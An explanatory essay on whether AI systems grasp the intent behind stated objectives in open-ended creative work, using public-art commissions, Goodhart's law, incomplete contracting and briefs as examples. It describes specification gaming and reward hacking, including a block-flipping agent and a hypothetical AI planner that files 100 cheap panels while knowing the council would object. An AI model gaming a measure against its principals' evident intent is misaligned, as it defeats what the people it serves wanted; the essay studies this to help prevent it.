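# Whether AI systems recognise the intent behind a stated objective in open-ended creative tasks

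## What it means to recognise the intent behind an objective

People who ask an AI system for a story, a picture or a plan rarely state everything they want. Suppose a city council has 1,000,000 euros for art and tells an AI planner to "put as many new artworks as possible in public places". The planner proposes 100 cheap printed panels of stock pictures at 10,000 euros each, most of which goes on permits, installation and insurance. This plan spends the budget, breaks no rule and provides more artworks than any rival plan, but nobody on the council wanted it. Four commissioned works at 250,000 euros each might have been much closer to what the councillors had in mind, although they would have scored far lower on the stated objective.

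The *stated objective* is what the person giving the task says or writes, including any measure of success. Here it is the council's sentence. The *intent* is what that person wants the work to achieve, whether or not they said it. We assume for now that the council wanted to give residents places worth stopping at. A *measure*, or proxy, is a quantity that someone uses to judge success in place of the intent. The city's measure is the number of new artworks. The *brief* is the written statement of a creative task's objective, its limits (here, the million euros and the public places) and any measure. The city's brief is a single sentence that includes the measure in the objective, so the two are easy to confuse.

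Recognising the intent still requires attention to the words. A city that lost a hundred panels in a flood might want exactly a hundred replacements, and a planner that offered it four bronzes would misread the order just as badly.

### Representing, acting and achieving

A system *represents* the intent if it holds information about what the person wants. If the planner, when asked, reliably says that the council would not be pleased with 100 stock pictures, and gives sensible reasons, it holds this information. Researchers can also look for the information without asking, with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tests whether they can read it from the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). A system *acts on* the intent if that information shapes what it produces. It *achieves* the intent if the product is good enough to do what the person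 wanted.

A planner can have some of these abilities and lack others. It may correctly predict the council's dismay and file the panels anyway, because the order was for as many as possible. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) provides evidence that language models represent communicative intent more reliably than they act on it. Another planner may understand the council, drop the panels and aim for a square where people linger, but lack the taste or knowledge of sculptors to succeed, and commission a dull bronze that people walk past. The remedy depends on the failure. A longer brief helps a planner that misread the council, but may not help one that read it correctly and still maximised the number of panels.

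Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, regardless of how much it knows or how capable it is. In his example, an assistant buys apples in the belief that the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the employer wanted. By the same standard, a planner that delivers murals because it sincerely believes the council wants them is aligned even if the council wanted sculpture, though it has failed to recognise the intent. Recognising intent is therefore largely a matter of what Christiano treats as knowledge. On his account, knowing more about the employer makes an assistant better but no more aligned. He granted that a broader definition would be defensible. He also considered the phrase "what H wants",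 where H is the person, even more problematic than "trying", and creative work supports that concern.

### Why creative tasks are harder than code or mathematics

An *open-ended task* has many acceptable results and no procedure that can verify which is right. Most mathematics and programming tasks are not open-ended, because a machine can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) classify creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation as open-ended, and cite an estimate that open-ended generation makes up 56.4% of the real use of language models.

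Some tasks are more open-ended than others. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies interactive web applications, where many different programs could satisfy one request and users don't state most of their criteria, but a machine can still check part of the result. The paper's grader gives 0 to an application in the wrong format or with faulty source code, 0.1 to one that fails at run time, and between 0.2 and 1 to one that works, depending on how well it meets a list of requirements. Public art is more open-ended. A clerk can check the budget, the permits and the number of works, but nobody has a list of requirements that would guarantee a good sculpture.

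Judgement is still possible without a verifier. Motwani and colleagues argue that recognising a compelling story is easier than writing one, even for the same model, and they tested this on two small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one that won most often. Even with only two drafts to choose from, the picked story beat a single draft more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts and the size of the model. However, a larger model, GPT-5.2, decided which story was better, so the experiment shows that a small model can anticipate a larger model's verdict, but not that it can anticipate the verdict of people such as a town council.

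People do not reliably agree either. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) lists low agreement between annotators among the persistent weaknesses of human evaluation of creative writing. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that experts who applied a set of creativity tests to stories reached a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Single tests ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Yet raters of the psychological depth of stories reached 0.72 on a comparable statistic. The annotators in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) agreed 91.6% of the time over 100 samples, more on the quality of the stories than on their diversity. That percentage is not corrected for chance, so it cannot be compared directly with the kappa of 0.41. Still, agreement varies too widely for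 taste to be simply private, and it seems to depend a good deal on what people are asked to judge.

Psychologists of art have reached a similar compromise. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016) divides judgements of beauty into shared taste, on which people agree, presumably because of features of the object, and private taste, which comes from each person's own history. Neither alone accounts for beauty. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (2023) cites a study in which some viewers responded best to works that evoked awe and others to works that evoked fear. A council buying art for a whole city is buying for both kinds of viewer, and a single score for "quality" averages over their differences.

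The last difficulty is that a person sometimes has an intent but cannot put it into words. In interviews for *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026), 10 of 12 video creators had this trouble, often because they did not know the professional terms for shot size or composition. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an image generator to make a street scene "feel more lively". The generator adds bright, saturated colours, and the user realises only on seeing them that this was not the idea.

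In other cases the intent does not exist yet. *Mylar* (2026) notes that creative intentions may begin vague and incomplete, and *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models how they become more specific. For example, a user wants a poem about "an animal", sees a draft about a dog, and realises that they want a poem about a pet. Designers in the user study for *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) kept adding, removing and rearranging parts of their plans as their understanding changed.

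A system could in principle work out an intent that a person has but hasn't expressed. If the council hasn't yet formed an intent, the planner has nothing to work out, and it would be unfair to fault the planner for missing it. The most useful thing the planner can do may be to show the council a few very different proposals and see which ones its members argue about.

### How a system comes to follow instructions

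Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, a stage called *pretraining*. The model learns grammar, facts and a great deal about what people tend to want when they ask for things, because people write about that so often. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions, so if someone types in a brief, it may continue the text with another brief. Image generators first train on captioned pictures and learn to produce a picture that fits a text.

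In human comparisons, people look at two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use those choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any new response a score. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), rewards learned this way underpin modern instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to do what its users ask. Developers can also tune image generators on comparisons. A comparison records which response an annotator preferred on the day, not which one the council would prefer, and the annotator may never have thought about public art.

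The scores then feed *reinforcement learning*: the model produces responses, each response earns a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. In the version that Motwani and colleagues use, the model writes a group of G responses to one request, and the advantage of response i is its reward less the average of the group:

A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that developers trained the city's planner with the number of artworks as its reward, and that it drafted four plans, of 100, 40, 8 and 4 works. The average is 38, so the advantages are +62, +2, −30 and −34. Training would push the planner towards the panels and would discourage the four commissions most. The advantages would be the same whether or not the planner could have said what the council wanted.

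For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. For open-ended work, it has to come from another source, such as a reward model or a judge that scores the response against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The judge is often an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's work. All of these are measures and share the weaknesses of other measures.

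All this training is over before the council writes its sentence, so the brief is text given to a model that already has habits. A measure can therefore misdirect the work either as the reward during training or as a number in the brief.

### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener's industrial example is closer to the city's panels. A factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people had better be quite sure that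 "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose ...". His warning concerned machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in before the action is complete. A council that reads the plan before signing anything can still step in, but it loses that advantage over the factory owner if it lets the planner place the orders.

The economist Charles Goodhart encountered the problem in measurement at the Bank of England, where he had helped to estimate how the public's demand for money varied with incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. Within a couple of years it had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank watched most closely, though it held for a narrower measure. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that such relationships became unreliable in most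 developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, which said that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control. Critics blamed the British breakdown on lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of rules, which made banks compete for deposits and so changed the behaviour being measured.

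*Goodhart's law* now refers more broadly to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises it. This can happen in several ways, some of which don't involve anyone trying to cheat.

In AI research, the corresponding failure is *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the stated measure by doing something the person did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it in much the same terms in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, and had by then collected around 60 cases. The best known dates from a time when researchers trained small agents from scratch in simulators. The designers of a stacking task wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Even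 for this simple task, the designers had failed to specify that the red block's top face should be above its bottom face and that the red block should line up with the blue one, though both conditions look obvious afterwards.

Specification gaming is called *reward hacking* when an agent learns such a trick during training on a flawed reward. The block-flipping Lego agent had only its reward to go by and no way of knowing what stacking is for. A language model like the planner has read many accounts of what people want from a public square, so it makes sense to ask whether it recognised the intent and filed the panels anyway.

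Krakovna and colleagues also noted that an unexpected solution can be a triumph, a difficulty that matters more in art than in stacking blocks. They cite Move 37, which astonished human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They put this move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. People who commission art often want to be surprised. A hundred panels by one good artist, spread through a city that had expected four bronzes, might turn out to be the best public art it ever bought. The stock pictures also score 100, so the council can tell the two plans apart only by considering what it wanted the money to achieve.

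## Stating the aims of a creative commission, with public art as the example

If a council can distinguish between two plans for public art only by what it wanted the money to achieve, it should write that aim down before it asks for plans. This is difficult, and was so before AI could make art. Some cities still realise what they wanted only after they have chosen something else.

### Why the aim is hard to write down

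Kingwell (2019), in *Does Public Art Have to Be Bad Art?*, introduces a set of philosophical articles with a minimal definition of public art as accessible, site-specific work for display in public spaces. Mary Beth Willard, one of the contributors, argues that accessibility and site-specificity are in tension, because a work that anyone can take in at a glance may have little to do with its site, while one that transforms the site may be hard to take in.

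Richard Serra's *Tilted Arc*, a long steel wall that stood in Manhattan's Federal Plaza from 1981 to 1989, illustrates this difficulty. It made the plaza harder to cross, and its opponents called it ugly. Serra, who had made it for that site, protested against its dismantling, saying "To remove the work is to destroy it". Kingwell considers it a work of genius. He may well be right, and so may an office worker who resented the detour every morning, even though a critic's score and a count of complaints would have led to opposite conclusions about the sculpture.

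Part of the trouble is that "the public" consists of several groups. Andrea Baldini, another contributor, argues that a work in a central square has a different public from one for a single neighbourhood, and that the people who enjoy a temporary work differ from those who pass a permanent one every day. In the invented city with its million euros, shopkeepers might want more visitors, an old mining district might want a memorial to its dead, and local sculptors might want the commissions. These are all reasonable aims, but it would be hard to satisfy everyone with one work. Writing every wish into the brief doesn't help much either. Kingwell thinks art by compromise or committee is unlikely to succeed, though he allows exceptions. He complains that a statue of three soldiers, later added to Maya Lin's Vietnam memorial in Washington, weakened the starkness of her design.

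Some effects of a public artwork take months or years to appear. *Deputy leader 'embarrassed, disappointed and frustrated' with state of Centre artwork* (Booth, 2026) reports that a work in Bristol city centre deteriorated so quickly after its unveiling in September 2025 that the council's deputy leader said the following February that she was embarrassed by it. She suspected the paint, which she understood to be the kind used on roads. A jury looking at a drawing would not have foreseen this. Opinions can also change. The National Gallery of Canada's purchase of Barnett Newman's *Voice of Fire* for 1.8 million dollars in 1989 caused a national row about the price, but Kingwell says it is now worth perhaps 40 million. The increase doesn't prove that visitors get anything from the work, but a council that judged a work by the letters it received in the first month would be judging too early.

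People who write a brief may also not realise that they have left something out. Kansas City invited artists from across the country to apply to create a permanent artwork for a parking garage in 18th and Vine, its historic jazz district. The three semifinalists it announced in January 2026 included no artists from the Kansas City area and no artists of colour. KBIA's *Kansas City reissues call for artists in 18th and Vine* (2026) reports that local artists felt shut out of a taxpayer-funded project, and that the director of the district's arts festival said an artist from elsewhere would not understand its special connection to the neighbourhood. The city's public art administrator blamed "missed signals" by himself and the art commission, and the city reopened the call to artists based in the metropolitan area.

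That satisfied the festival director, but a home address is itself a proxy. It fits the aim of supporting local artists fairly well. It is a much cruder measure of whether an artist knows 18th and Vine, because it admits a painter who moved to the suburbs last year and excludes one who grew up nearby and now lives in Chicago.

### Grand Rapids and the five-star tie

A dispute in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in December 2026 did not involve AI, but it shows what can happen when a city uses several rules without a clear order among them. Residents rated three designs for a city-funded mural, and two tied at an average of five stars, one with 3,162 votes and the other with 1,527. A committee chose the design with fewer votes, for its history. The design with more votes portrayed Breonna Taylor, a Black woman whom police shot dead in her home in 2020. Its artist called on the city to be more open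 about how it chooses artwork, according to Wheaton (2026), in *Grand Rapids mural selection sparks concerns over how city-funded artwork is selected*.

An average rating measures how much a design pleased the people who rated it, however few they were. A mural for a small neighbourhood therefore isn't penalised for attracting few votes, but a design that ten of the artist's friends give five stars also beats one that 3,000 strangers rate at 4.9. The number of votes measures how many people cared enough to respond, so it favours designs with wide appeal or with supporters who share the link effectively. Neither number shows which part of the city's history belongs on the wall, but a committee can discuss that.

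An average of exactly five would have required all 4,689 votes to be five stars, so the city presumably rounded, which could have hidden a real difference between the designs. When both averages are close to the maximum, the number of votes is roughly the number of people who loved each design, so the vote count would have been a sensible tie-break if the city wanted to please as many residents as possible. If the city mainly wanted to mark its history, it could have used the ratings to remove designs that people disliked and let the committee choose from the rest. Either procedure is defensible, as long as residents know before they vote which one the city is using.

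The same city had recently issued a clearer call, in September 2026, for artists to create a memorial to gun violence in its Third Ward. *Grand Rapids seeks artists to create gun violence memorial* (Witkos, 2026) reports that the call stated both the purpose of the work and who would judge the proposals. People may still disagree about the result, but they will know what it was meant to be.

### Elbląg and the vote by likes

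Elbląg, a city in northern Poland, wanted a mural for the 780th anniversary of its town charter. In the spring, *Co zmalować na 780-lecie?* ("What shall we paint for the 780th?"), an article on the local news site portel.pl, told readers to get their cameras ready for a new Instagram hit. The wall faced a shopping centre on a busy street. The region had provided 26,100 złoty and the city had promised the same amount, but nobody had yet said what the mural would show, except that it would have some link to the anniversary.

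On Friday 4 September 2026 the city of Elbląg posted two AI-made mural designs on social media and promised to paint the one that got more likes. Commenters called them kitsch, an embarrassment and AI slop. The next day the city stopped the vote and invited residents to send in their own designs, as portel.pl's *Mural na 780-lecie Elbląga jednak inaczej. Miasto wycofało swoje projekty* reported. People could use likes to choose between the two designs, but not to reject both. If the city had counted the likes and ignored the comments, it would probably have painted a mural that many residents found ridiculous.

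The second attempt also failed. The city asked Galeria EL, its municipal art centre, to assess the residents' designs, but still published no rules and offered no fee, according to portel.pl's *Projekty murali oceni zespół Galerii EL*. The gallery's panel found none of the ten proposals suitable. portel.pl, which had suggested a proper competition in an earlier article, then announced in *Jednak będzie konkurs na mural* that there would be one after all.

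This time the artists had a brief. portel.pl's *Konkurs na mural z okazji 780-lecia Elbląga* (2026) gives the wall's dimensions (about 10.8 by 11.3 metres), a prize of 7,000 złoty and the mural's purpose, to tell the story of Elbląg in a creative and contemporary way. The design had to suit the historic surroundings and be the entrant's own work. The jury would look above all for an original idea, artistic quality and a good connection between the city's history and the language of contemporary art. Thirty-five people sent in 40 designs, and on 9 November the jury chose one by Karolina Fabia, according to portel.pl's *Wybrali projekt muralu na 780-lecie* (2026). She had drawn the city as a mound of its own buildings in chronological order, with the medieval walls at the bottom and the newest buildings at the top.

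The better brief probably helped, but the competition also brought a prize, a longer deadline and a jury, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the wording. Voting on Facebook does not by itself explain why the first attempt went wrong. Portel.pl's *Mural na okrągłą rocznicę Biennale Form Przestrzennych* describes how a jury in Elbląg picked the two best of 19 designs for a mural in 2025, and residents then chose between them on the city's Facebook page. The jury had already checked that either design would be acceptable before residents voted.

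### Faults in the picture and objections to its maker

"AI slop" can mean that a picture is bad, or that a person should have made it instead of a machine. These complaints call for different remedies. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether the objector would accept a flawless machine-made picture in the same place.

In September 2026 a pub in Bristol, the Jolly Colliers, displayed a large AI-made mural of local sights. Newsbeast's *«Ξηλώθηκε» το γκράφιτι που έγινε με τη βοήθεια ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the BBC and the local outlet Bristol 24/7, lists the mural's mistakes. The mural got the Cabot Tower wrong and made the steamship *Great Britain* far too small. In its version of a famous Banksy, a one-legged figure replaced the teddy bear that throws a petrol bomb at riot police. A careful editor could have corrected these mistakes from photographs, but that would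 not have answered the objection of a member of the Bristol Mural Collective. She said that AI designs undermine artists' work and that the group was sad and frustrated that the pub had not supported an artist. The pub's owner called the mural a temporary solution and said it looked forward to working with local artists on something more permanent, and the mural was gone by 25 September.

The Jolly Colliers had already been the site of a work more closely tied to the place. Art UK's catalogue entry *Malago Vale* records a 2022 mural on the pub's side wall that commemorates an explosion at a nearby colliery. An image generator could also have depicted the colliery if someone had thought to ask for it. A fuller brief can therefore give an AI system some of what makes a work belong to its site, but it cannot make the system a local artist.

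The dispute in Scarborough, on the Yorkshire coast, was almost entirely about who made the artwork. For the town's 400th anniversary, North Yorkshire Council put up a trail of giant deckchairs with artwork based on AI-generated images, and local artists complained that it should have commissioned them instead. *AI row erupts over Scarborough's 400th birthday deckchairs* (Eichler, 2026) reports the council's reply that the public had responded well and that the agency responsible, a North Yorkshire firm, had won a competitive process and used AI alongside its team's own skills. The public's response is evidence that people liked the deckchairs, but it doesn't address the artists' complaint that they should have been given the work. The choice of a Yorkshire agency does, at least partly.

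In Elbląg the authorship was less clear. The city said that an artist who had already painted murals there had prepared the AI designs free of charge, but it would not name the artist. A human artist may therefore have contributed considerably to the designs. Portel.pl also mentions a muralist in Gniezno, another Polish city, who admitted using AI but said he had started from his own work, and that mural went ahead despite the criticism. People who object to AI authorship may object because an artist loses a fee, because no person answers for the work, or because nobody who knows the place was involved. Kansas City's artists made the first and third complaints about human competitors from other states, so those complaints are not specific to AI. If the invented council wants its money to support local artists, a planner that designs four excellent sculptures by itself has missed part of the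 intent.

### Briefs as incomplete contracts

Nobody could have listed all these troubles in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that anyone who gives instructions normally faces this problem, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades as incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. The counterpart in AI is a reward function R(s, a), which gives a value to each action a in each state s. A designer sets R sensibly for the states they think about, but R also gives values in all the others, and the system acts on those values. The city's order in effect sets R, in every state, to the number of new artworks, even when each artwork is a stock picture on a cheap panel.

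Even a simple contract has such gaps. A farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas to a buyer next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Neither of them means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons why people leave contracts incomplete. People can't think of everything, and thinking and drafting take time. Some terms are useless because no court could check them, and "the sculpture shall be moving" would be one. People also leave terms open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a third party decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should therefore try to leave rewards incomplete in a sensible way.

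They also suggest that it can be wise to leave an easily measured outcome out of an AI system's reward when other important outcomes cannot be included. They draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who considered a teacher responsible for both test scores, which are easy to measure, and creative problem-solving, which is not. A school that pays by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better with a fixed salary. In the public art commission, the number of artworks is like the test score, and the council can record it but leave it out of the reward.

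Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also want AI systems to be able to read the norms that people follow without being told, and they advise against building in a fixed list. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human mover on the same terms walks round it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred. This seems to be the best reason for stating a purpose in a brief, since a mover who knows what the boxes are for can work out how much the vase matters.

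The comparison has limits, some of which the two authors acknowledge. A human contractor has their own interests, while an AI system's goals come from its designers, at least in principle. The robot they described in 2018 also had little to go on besides its reward, whereas a language model has read a great deal about vases and town squares and so can fill many gaps unaided. But the officials in Kansas City had lived among the relevant people and customs and still missed an implied term that local artists thought obvious. An AI planner that has only read about the city could miss it too.

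### A form for the brief

A usable brief for creative work has six parts: the purpose, whose purpose it is, the measure, the limits, what would count as failure, and who decides ties. The purpose lets the planner fill gaps in the brief. Stating whose purpose it is settles in advance which public comes first, and this would have mattered a good deal in Federal Plaza. The measure gets its own line so that nobody mistakes it for the purpose, and the council may leave that line empty. The limits are requirements a clerk can check. A description of failure gives the judges grounds for rejecting every proposal, which the likes in Elbląg could not provide. The last part names the people who decide what the rest of the brief leaves unsettled, whether that is a tie or a case nobody foresaw.

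The city's order might then read as follows. Its details and figures are invented for illustration.

| Part | The order, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give people places in the city where they want to stop, and where they will still want to stop in ten years. |
| Whose purpose | The council's, on behalf of people who live or work near each site. If their wishes conflict with those of visitors, the neighbours come first. |
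| Measure | None to maximise. Record the number of works and their cost. After one year and again after five, count the people who stop and ask neighbours what they think. |
| Limits | 1,000,000 euros, including permits, insurance and ten years of upkeep. At least half of the fees go to artists from the region. No work blocks a step-free route. Every proposal declares any AI-generated images. |
| Failure | People walk past the works, or neighbours want them gone. The works could stand in any other city. The plan buys a large number of works by making each one poor. |
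| Who decides ties | Three residents, an artist and a councillor. A public vote advises them, and they publish their reasons. |

The hundred stock pictures now fail on at least two counts. The four commissioned works might pass, though the council would still have to look at them. A hundred panels by one good artist also remain possible, as they should. The city that lost its panels in a flood would instead begin with "replace the hundred panels we lost", where the number is part of the purpose.

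Limits are among the easier of these lines for the council to write, and they are also easy to postpone. In Elbląg a resident proposed lighting up the former Dominican church that houses Galeria EL, and city departments approved the idea for a public vote. The gallery's director pointed out that nobody had consulted the neighbours about glare or the heritage conservator about the walls, and that the proposal did not say who would pay for the electricity. portel.pl's *Podświetlać czy nie podświetlać?* reports that the city replied that these matters could wait until the project went ahead. Leaving terms open for later is normal in contracts, but here residents would be voting without knowing whether the conservator would allow the project or what it would cost to run.

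A stated purpose can also be read too literally. If the council rewarded the planner for the number of people who stopped, it might well get a free ice-cream stand, so the count is only something to look at afterwards. The council may also want to change the first line once it has seen some proposals.

### Whether a brief can hold creative worth at all

Hua and Raley would distrust much of this apparatus. Their essay *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) attacks what they call optimisation culture, the belief that value consists only of measurable improvement along fixed scales. They trace it from the training of language models back to the audits and performance indicators of modern institutions, and quote the version of Goodhart's law that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about British universities.

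Their central argument concerns deviation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so anyone can calculate how surprising a word is:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | the text so far)

A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, whether it is a blunder or witty. People were delighted in 2019 when the language model GPT-2 continued a story about a herd of unicorns in the Andes by giving the animals four horns, but not when language models invented legal citations. Hua and Raley argue that no score can separate these cases, because a deviation becomes an invention only when somebody interprets it as one. They don't think a model trained to judge would solve the problem, since it learns from precedent and will fail to recognise work that changes what counts as good. The one-legged figure in Bristol fits their argument quite well. On a wall of local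 landmarks it was a mistake, but a street artist who took a leg off Banksy's bear on purpose might have been making a joke about Bristol's favourite painting.

The essay also offers some evidence that rewarding originality can fail to produce more varied work. It cites a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave standard creativity tasks to 22 language models. Judged individually, the models' answers scored as well as people's, but they resembled one another far more than people's did. When the researchers told the models to be bold and original and offered a 200-dollar prize, the ratings of individual answers rose but the range of answers stayed the same. Standard creativity tasks differ greatly from making a sculpture or writing a novel, and the essay's praise of GPT-2 is based on hand-picked favourites. Even so, a council that asked several AI planners for "something original" might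 find the proposals oddly alike.

The argument works against treating a score as the whole of artistic worth, but it has much less force against a brief that rewards no score and leaves the verdict to people. Hua and Raley accept that optimisation works when a machine can check the target, as in the search for new algorithms, and a machine could check most of the limits in the city's brief. They also admire writers who work under strict rules, such as Georges Perec, who wrote a novel without the letter e. His rule pushed him away from conventional prose, and an awkward site or a small budget might push a sculptor away from conventional work. They say that one could at least argue with the schoolmasters and academies that used to guard good language, and it is likewise easier to argue with five named people who publish their reasons than with an average star rating.

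This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because judges with a written brief will tend to choose the work that fits it. The jury in Elbląg said that Fabia's design best met the competition's assumptions, but a better, more unusual design might have lost because it didn't fit them. The city could allow its five judges to accept a proposal that breaks the brief, as long as they explain why. It would sometimes get a bad work this way, but it might also get a good one that nobody would have known how to ask for.

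Alice Helliwell (2024) observes in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that people who want AI to share human values usually mean moral values, although their framing of the problem also covers aesthetic ones. She uses examples from computer vision to suggest that AI may already be out of line with human values in art, and argues that we don't want full alignment there. If she is right, a planner that reproduced the council's taste perfectly might be a worse adviser than one with odd preferences of its own.

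But a council's intent can differ from its taste. It may want to buy something that it does not yet like, and it can say so in the first line of the brief. A planner would then follow the intent by proposing a work foreign to everyone's taste rather than another agreeable bronze. Helliwell's argument therefore gives the council a reason to ask for departures from its taste, but it does not justify a planner ignoring the budget or blocking the step-free route. How much strangeness to allow also depends on the site. Visitors to a gallery have chosen to go in, but as Kingwell points out, people who use a public square have not chosen the art in it. The council could reasonably let a planner take greater risks with a work that comes down after a month than with one that residents will walk past for thirty years.

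## Checking where a measure departs from its purpose

The rewritten brief leaves the council with no measure to maximise, but many people who commission art have to use one. A funder may want a number for its annual report, or two officials may have to compare 300 proposals by Friday. They need to know how far they can optimise for a measure before it stops helping them, and they can learn much of this before spending any money.

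### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that break the link between a goal and the proxy someone optimises for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not fix another. The city examples below are invented.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a jury gives each of 40 mural designs a mark out of ten after a single look, and the mark M is the design's real merit G plus a random error:

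M = G + error

When a council chooses a mural design by jury marks, the design with the top mark is probably good, but the jury has probably also overrated it, so the finished mural will tend to disappoint. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes this kind of failure as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' theorem gives a correction. If merit and error both follow bell curves, the marks average 6, and error causes half of their variation, then the best estimate for a design with a mark of 9 is 7.5. The council should therefore expect less of the winner than its mark suggests, but still pick it unless some marks are noisier than others.

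Extremal failure happens at values far outside past experience. Suppose a city notices that its taller sculptures draw more visitors, so it orders the tallest one it can afford. It may have assumed a straight-line relationship because the curve is hard to see among sculptures between two and six metres high. Or the relationship may change abruptly at some height, because a very tall statue needs a fence and warning lights, and nobody can sit at its feet. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more powerful.

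Causal failure happens when an intervention changes the relationship that made the measure useful. Suppose a sensor counts the people who stop at a sculpture, and people stop because they like it. The council then moves a pedestrian crossing so that everyone has to wait beside the sculpture. The count rises, but it no longer indicates whether anyone likes the sculpture. Editing the sensor's figures would have the same effect. The council might also act on a shared cause. A busy location brings a work both more admirers and more photographs online, so if every new work goes into the busiest square, the number of photographs becomes a weaker guide to which works people admire. The busiest square may still be a good place for art. As Manheim and Garrabrant point out, this kind of intervention can weaken a measure without making the overall outcome worse.

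Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. For example, a city might choose murals by counting likes, and red murals might get more likes for reasons unrelated to their quality. A drinks company that wants its brand on walls could learn this and submit designs in its own shade of red. It doesn't need to rig the vote, because it knows the measure in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "cobra effect" for cases where the incentive itself creates the motive. The name comes from a doubtful story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes for the money. Similarly, a contractor whom a city paid for each artwork might cut one mural into ten.

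The commentary *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Both complaints seem fair. The city could stop the contractor by paying him a fixed fee, but that wouldn't stop the drinks company. The types also occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. When the invented council asks its planner for as many artworks as possible, the planner changes the price of a work, which the council had never thought of as variable. This resembles a cobra effect, and it also takes the city far outside its experience.

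### The count of artworks and their value to residents

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each work costs 10,000 euros to install, whatever it is. In thousands of euros, a plan with n works leaves 1000/n − 10 for making each one. Suppose also that a work's value to residents is the square root of the money spent on making it, so that four times the money doubles the value. The value of the whole plan is then

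V(n) = n × √(1000/n − 10) = √(1000n − 10n²)

This formula is invented, and its results are useful only for comparing one plan with another.

| Number of works | Spent on making each work (thousand euros) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 62 |
| 10 | 90 | 95 |
| 25 | 30 | 137 |
| 50 | 10 | 158 |
| 75 | 3.3 | 137 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An eleventh work adds 10% to the count. It also cuts the making budget of each work from 90,000 to about 81,000 euros, which lowers the value of each by about 5%, so residents gain overall. A 91st work adds only about 1% to the count and lowers the value of each by about 6%, so residents lose. The two effects balance at 50 works, but the count keeps rising until no money is left to make the art.

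A council that had only bought between 5 and 40 works would always have seen the count and the value rise together. It could reasonably conclude that the count was a good measure, and within that range it would be right.

Even a measure that correlated very highly with its purpose in past cases can fail when a system optimises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a text generator with three possible answers. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it also responds to a superficial feature that is abundant in the third answer. Across the generator's ordinary output, the correlation between reward and acceptability works out at about 0.88. Yet a system that picks the answer with the highest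 reward will always choose the third, which is the least acceptable.

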